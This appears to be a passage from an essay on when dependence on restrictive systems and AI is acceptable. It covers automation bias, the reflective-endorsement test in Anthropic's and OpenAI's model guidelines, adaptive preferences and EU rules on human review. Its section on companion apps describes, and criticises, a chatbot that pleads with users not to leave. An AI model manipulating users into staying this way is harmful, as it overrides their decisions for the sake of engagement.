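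Testing traumatic bonding would require a second comparison, in which half of each group had a coach that was always warm and half had one that was unpredictably warm or cold. The theory predicts the strongest attachment in people with both the restriction and the unpredictable coach. With 400 people in each of the two original groups, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference, a fifth of a standard deviation, between them. Finding out whether restriction and unpredictability strengthen each other's effects would take roughly four times as many people.

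The researchers would also have to keep surveying people who quit, because dropouts could distort the results, as they probably did in the speed-limiter trials.

Participants in such an experiment must be free to leave, so it could test only mild restrictions. Even if the lock had no effect on attachment, a system that people can't escape might. A state with a speed-limiter program could come closer to testing this by randomly assigning each driver a limiter that allows either a few overrides a month or none. When the court orders ended, the state could let every driver keep the device for free, exchange it for another maker's or have it removed.

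## When dependence on a restrictive system is acceptable

A driver who keeps a speed limiter after her court order ends probably wants it. That doesn't settle whether depending on it is good for her, or whether the court was right to impose it. People can want things that harm them, and a restriction can be justified even if everyone under it dislikes it.

### The case for restriction

A restrictive system may reduce errors, save effort, protect other people or help with self-control. Whichever benefit its defenders have in mind, their argument needs the same four premises:

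1. People who are free to choose sometimes choose badly, for themselves or for others.
2. The system prevents more harm than it causes.
3. No milder system would do nearly as well.
4. The benefit is worth more than the options people lose.

The claim that no milder measure would work is often the weakest part of the case for restriction. Strict lists worked better than lenient ones in the photograph experiment, but a hospital might get better results by highlighting five conditions on a full list. It would have to test both. Saving effort is a particularly poor reason to restrict choice, because a good default saves almost as much. A shopper who doesn't want to compare twenty kettles can take the first one even if the website shows them all.

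Self-control is a better reason to accept dependence on a restrictive system, since a reminder does little for someone who knows she will ignore it. This reason justifies the restriction only if she chose it or would have chosen it.

Protecting other people is the only one of the four benefits that can justify a restriction against a person's settled wishes. A speed limiter protects pedestrians whether or not the driver approves of it. But protecting others justifies only the measures it requires, which can include capping a reckless driver's speed but not selling her location history.

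### Losing the skill to judge

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, present two arguments against careless reliance on AI in decisions. Both concern autonomy within a particular field, such as medicine or lending. The argument about skill runs roughly as follows:

1. People govern themselves in a field only if they can tell whether their decisions serve their goals.
2. Relying on AI can weaken this ability.
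3. Relying on AI can therefore make people less autonomous in that field.

The damage can be immediate, because AI systems seldom signal that they are failing. A radiologist knows that an MRI scan will be inaccurate if the patient breathes at the wrong moment, and can pause it. She has no such cue when an AI misreads the image, so she doesn't know when to stop and think. Skills may also fade over time. In a study by Wessel that Buijsman and colleagues cite, financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do tasks unaided as they relied more on decision-support software.

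The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence that people fail to notice errors. Buijsman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Darvishi and colleagues in which students gave worse feedback on each other's work after they lost an AI's prompts. But the experiment compared this with the feedback they gave while they had the prompts, so they may have done worse only because they lost a useful tool. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, which measured doctors before they had AI, found no clear loss of skill.

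Losing some skills doesn't matter. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may be better off writing less code on her own if she achieves more with an AI. Nor are they worried that calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, because calculators rarely fail and their serious failures are fairly easy to spot. Dependence therefore seems tolerable if the system is reliable, its failures are obvious and people could cope without it for a while. Diagnosis software that silently drops a condition doesn't meet the second requirement, however accurate it is on average.

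Their argument concerns advice that people can refuse. A strict restriction adds a different problem, because a doctor who keeps her skill still can't use it if the software rejects her answer. Regular practice without the AI, which Buijsman and colleagues recommend, would preserve her skill but wouldn't give her any more say in the decision.

### Values that change unnoticed

The other argument is about whether people's values remain their own:

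1. A change in someone's values is her own only if she could become aware of it.
2. AI systems can change people's values without their noticing.
3. People who rely on AI may therefore end up acting on values that aren't their own.

In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards the model's side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, compared with 30% when it didn't. Vicente and Matute found that people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making the AI's errors when they later worked without it.

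These studies show that an AI's influence can go unnoticed and last, at least briefly, after people stop using it. But they measured opinions about social media and errors in classifying images, not central values. Buijsman and colleagues infer that small shifts may add up over years of use, which is possible but untested.

The awareness condition is also hard to define. Buijsman and colleagues require only that a person could *in principle* notice the change. Jakesch's participants could have noticed if someone had told them about the bias, so they meet the condition on a loose reading. A strict reading would also exclude many ordinary values, since most people pick up attitudes to money from their parents without noticing. The objection is more convincing if someone else profits from the change and has a reason to hide it. It therefore applies better to a video service that gradually shifts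 a viewer's politics to keep her watching than to an assistant that happens to have opinions.

Software that hides options can also make people act against values they still hold. Buijsman and colleagues borrow an example from Karlan, in which a hiring manager lets an AI cut 250 applicants to five or six. She is committed to treating everyone fairly, but the filter may be biased. Because she never meets the people it rejected, she has little chance of discovering any bias.

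### Deferring against the evidence

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two failings. Weak automation bias, which it regards as negligence, is following a system without checking evidence one could easily have checked. Strong automation bias is following a system despite having seen evidence against its output.

Automation bias can be strong. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in tissue samples were cancerous, first alone and then with an AI. In 67 of 560 cases, they adopted an AI estimate that contradicted their own, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. In a money game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, people who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate still cooperated 44% of the time when an AI advised it, compared with 6% in the control group.

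Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such deference interferes with the person's autonomy. Suppose a radiologist sees that a lung nodule has spiky edges, knows that the patient smokes heavily and concludes that the nodule is probably dangerous. If she then discharges him because the software labels it benign, her action contradicts her own judgment. The researchers concede that there may be no contradiction if she was unsure and trusted the software more than herself. Even then, they argue, something has gone wrong if the software keeps making mistakes and her trust never falls.

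Their other argument concerns what she owes the patient:

1. Someone whose decision could gravely harm another person must be able to justify it by the facts of the case.
2. A person who sets aside contrary evidence because a system is usually right can't do so.
3. She therefore fails in her duty.

All their examples involve errors, but none of these premises depends on the outcome. If the argument is sound, it also applies to a radiologist who ignores what she saw and turns out to be right by luck. She still has no adequate answer if the patient asks why she discharged him.

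A system's record is arguably a fact about the case. If the software has been right in 70% of its past disagreements with a radiologist, most patients would want her to give that a lot of weight. Jovchevski and colleagues partly agree. They accept that deference can be rational when a system is far more accurate than people and people can't check it, and they don't object to following its output after real deliberation. The radiologist's duty is therefore to weigh the evidence, and she can do so while agreeing with the software nearly every time.

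If the software accepts no other answer, the radiologist is complying with it rather than choosing to defer to it. The hospital removed her choice, so the hospital owes the patient a justification for relying on the software. Saying that the software is usually right is no better a justification from the hospital than from her.

### Approval on reflection

These arguments are compatible with a lot of harmless reliance, so companies and users need a way to distinguish it from harmful reliance. A popular approach comes from philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who held that a motive is a person's own if she endorses it when she thinks about it. Applied to technology, this means relying on a system is acceptable if the person would approve of it on reflection.

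Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave, adopts this test almost word for word: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." A user who wants a short program, for instance, may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

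OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, to which it added a section in October 2025 discouraging language or behaviour that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, according to Search Engine Journal.

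A new section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits the model from having any kind of relationship with a user that undermines her capacity or desire for meaningful relationships with people. The model should also leave major decisions to her. If she asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, it should help her work out what has changed instead of telling her to leave him. The section has the highest level of authority, so a developer who builds a companion app on the model can't override the section.

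OpenAI has since regrouped the Model Spec's rules around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He notes that the model should now check with users who might, on reflection, not endorse their own requests, which brings OpenAI closer to Anthropic. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the update (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

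OpenAI's 2025 section on relationships differs from Anthropic's test because a user's approval can't lift the limit. A man who has thought hard about it and would rather talk to a chatbot than to people might pass Anthropic's test, unless Claude had reason to infer that the arrangement was bad for him. A fixed limit protects people whose judgment the relationship has already distorted, but it also overrides the choices of people who have judged well.

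Both companies' rules are hard to apply because the model has to infer what someone would think on reflection, often from a single conversation. The rules also govern only how a model behaves towards users, so they wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from withdrawing GPT-4o.

### When the restriction produces the approval

The main objection to the test is that people's approval may be an adaptive preference:

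1. Under the test, relying on a system is acceptable if the person would approve of it on reflection.
2. Living under a restriction can make people approve of it.
3. Approval that a restriction has produced is no evidence in the restriction's favour.
4. The test can therefore pass a system *because* it restricts people.

If people become less opposed to restrictions they can't escape, a company could improve its results by making its product harder to leave. Buijsman and colleagues make a related point about theories based only on whether a person endorses her motives now. These theories assume that she formed her present values in an acceptable way.

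Such approval is still some evidence, because people can also learn from living under a restriction that it does them little harm. The test therefore needs a way to distinguish this learning from adaptation.

One remedy is to ask people before the restriction starts, when it can't yet have shaped their views, but they also know least about it then. Support for the limiter among the Tilburg drivers peaked months before they got the cars, probably because of publicity. Asking early also doesn't help people whose options are already poor, since a courier with no other offer may agree to almost anything.

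Another option is to ask people after a period without the system, when they have experienced both conditions and are no longer restricted. The break must be long enough for the system's influence to fade. Vicente and Matute's participants still showed the AI's bias after the AI was removed, and someone who has just stopped talking to an AI companion may want it back most in the first few days.

A further safeguard is to require that people can leave a system without losing much. This protects against errors in measuring approval, because a person who was mistaken about the system can change her mind. The requirement needs adjusting for commitment devices, which are useless if people can cancel them at the moment of temptation. In the phone experiment, changes to the limits took effect the next day, which solved this problem.

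If a person's answers differ, the one she gives after a long break from the system deserves the most weight. If she disliked the idea of the system beforehand but would choose it again after a few months without it, she has probably learned something.

### Four systems under the test

The table applies these checks to four systems. The entries describe typical cases.

| System | Approval beforehand | Approval after a break | Exit |
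|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limiter | Common among volunteers | 54% of the British drivers asked would have one voluntarily | Easy if voluntary, none during a court order |
| Self-set app limit | Yes, since the person chose it | She decides again whenever she renews it | After a short delay |
| Ride-hailing app | Of the job, but often without knowing how it sets fares | Depends on what other work the driver found | Logging off, with loss of income |
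| Companion that pleads with users to stay | Probably rare for the pleading itself | Little evidence | Possible but painful |

Dependence on a speed limiter is clearly acceptable if the driver installed it herself and would do so again. She wanted it because she would speed without it, so her reliance on it isn't a reason to object to it. A driver under a court order may never approve of the limiter, but her approval isn't needed because the order is meant to protect other people. Her objections can still help the court settle the details. If she says she needs to be able to speed up in an emergency, the court should consider whether allowing a few overrides a month would make the roads any less safe.

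Dependence on a limit that a person sets for herself is the clearest acceptable case, provided she can loosen the limit after a delay. It could still be unacceptable if the limit turns out to be much stricter than she expected, or if the company providing it makes it harder to remove than to install.

The test gives different results for different features of the ride-hailing app. After careful thought, a driver may approve of choosing her own hours and letting the app pick her trips, but she can't reflect properly on a fare formula she has never seen. If she has no other way to pay her rent, her staying with the app is weak evidence that she approves of these features. The company could make her approval more meaningful by showing her how it calculates fares and letting her take her ratings to a rival.

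**The pleading companion.** Pleading works by keeping a user in the conversation after she has decided to say goodbye. She might love the companion on reflection and still want the pleading to stop, so the company should at least let her turn it off. Anthropic's and OpenAI's stated aims both count against such messages. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company aims for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit people.

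A harder case is a user who asks for a clingy character, much as someone might choose a sad film. The character passes the test if she chose it knowingly, would choose it again after a month away and can switch it off. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the character would still be unacceptable if it put her off human relationships. That seems right if she is 15 or already isolated, but it is much less clear if she is an adult with a full social life.

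### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as credit scoring, hiring and many medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The latest consolidated text has the current dates for particular systems.

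Companion apps usually fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation, which has applied since February 2025, could cover some of them. But the ban applies only if an app materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, so a message pleading with a user not to leave would probably be legal.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

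Platform workers have a more specific protection under a 2024 EU directive, which requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had to put the directive into national law by December 2, 2026.

### When the reviewer defers

A right to human review gives people little protection if the reviewer approves whatever the software decided. Suppose a bank's software rejects 1,000 loan applications, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewers who study every file might catch 60 of the 100 errors. If they study only one file in ten and approve the software's decision on the rest, they would catch about 6. The other 94 wrongly rejected applicants would still have no loan, though the bank could tell them that a person had looked at their case.

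The bank might also argue that its decisions are no longer *solely* automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply. To counter this argument, European data protection authorities have issued guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An applicant may still struggle to prove that her reviewer spent only ten seconds on the file.

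Jovchevski and colleagues consider the same mistake morally worse when a human defers to the system than when the system has full authority to decide. The harm to the applicant is the same either way. But a bank that promises human judgment and doesn't provide it has also misled her, and because she believes someone has already checked, she may not look for help elsewhere.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias, as the AI Act emphasises, only partly addresses over-reliance. In Skitka's experiment, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Reviewers may also defer for reasons other than bias. NarxCare, an American system, estimates whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. A doctor may therefore follow its advice despite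 knowing that it is wrong.

Review is more useful when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. NarxCare can count painkillers that a patient bought for a pet, and a patient who can explain this to someone who can correct the record has a remedy, even if the reviewer otherwise trusts the software. Reviewers can also work independently of the software. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening by Dembrower and colleagues, a radiologist and an AI read the scans separately, so the radiologist couldn't defer to the AI, and a warning from either was enough to send a patient for further tests.

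A bank could use the same method for appeals by giving the reviewer the applicant's file without the software's decision. It could also check whether reviewers do more than approve by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.
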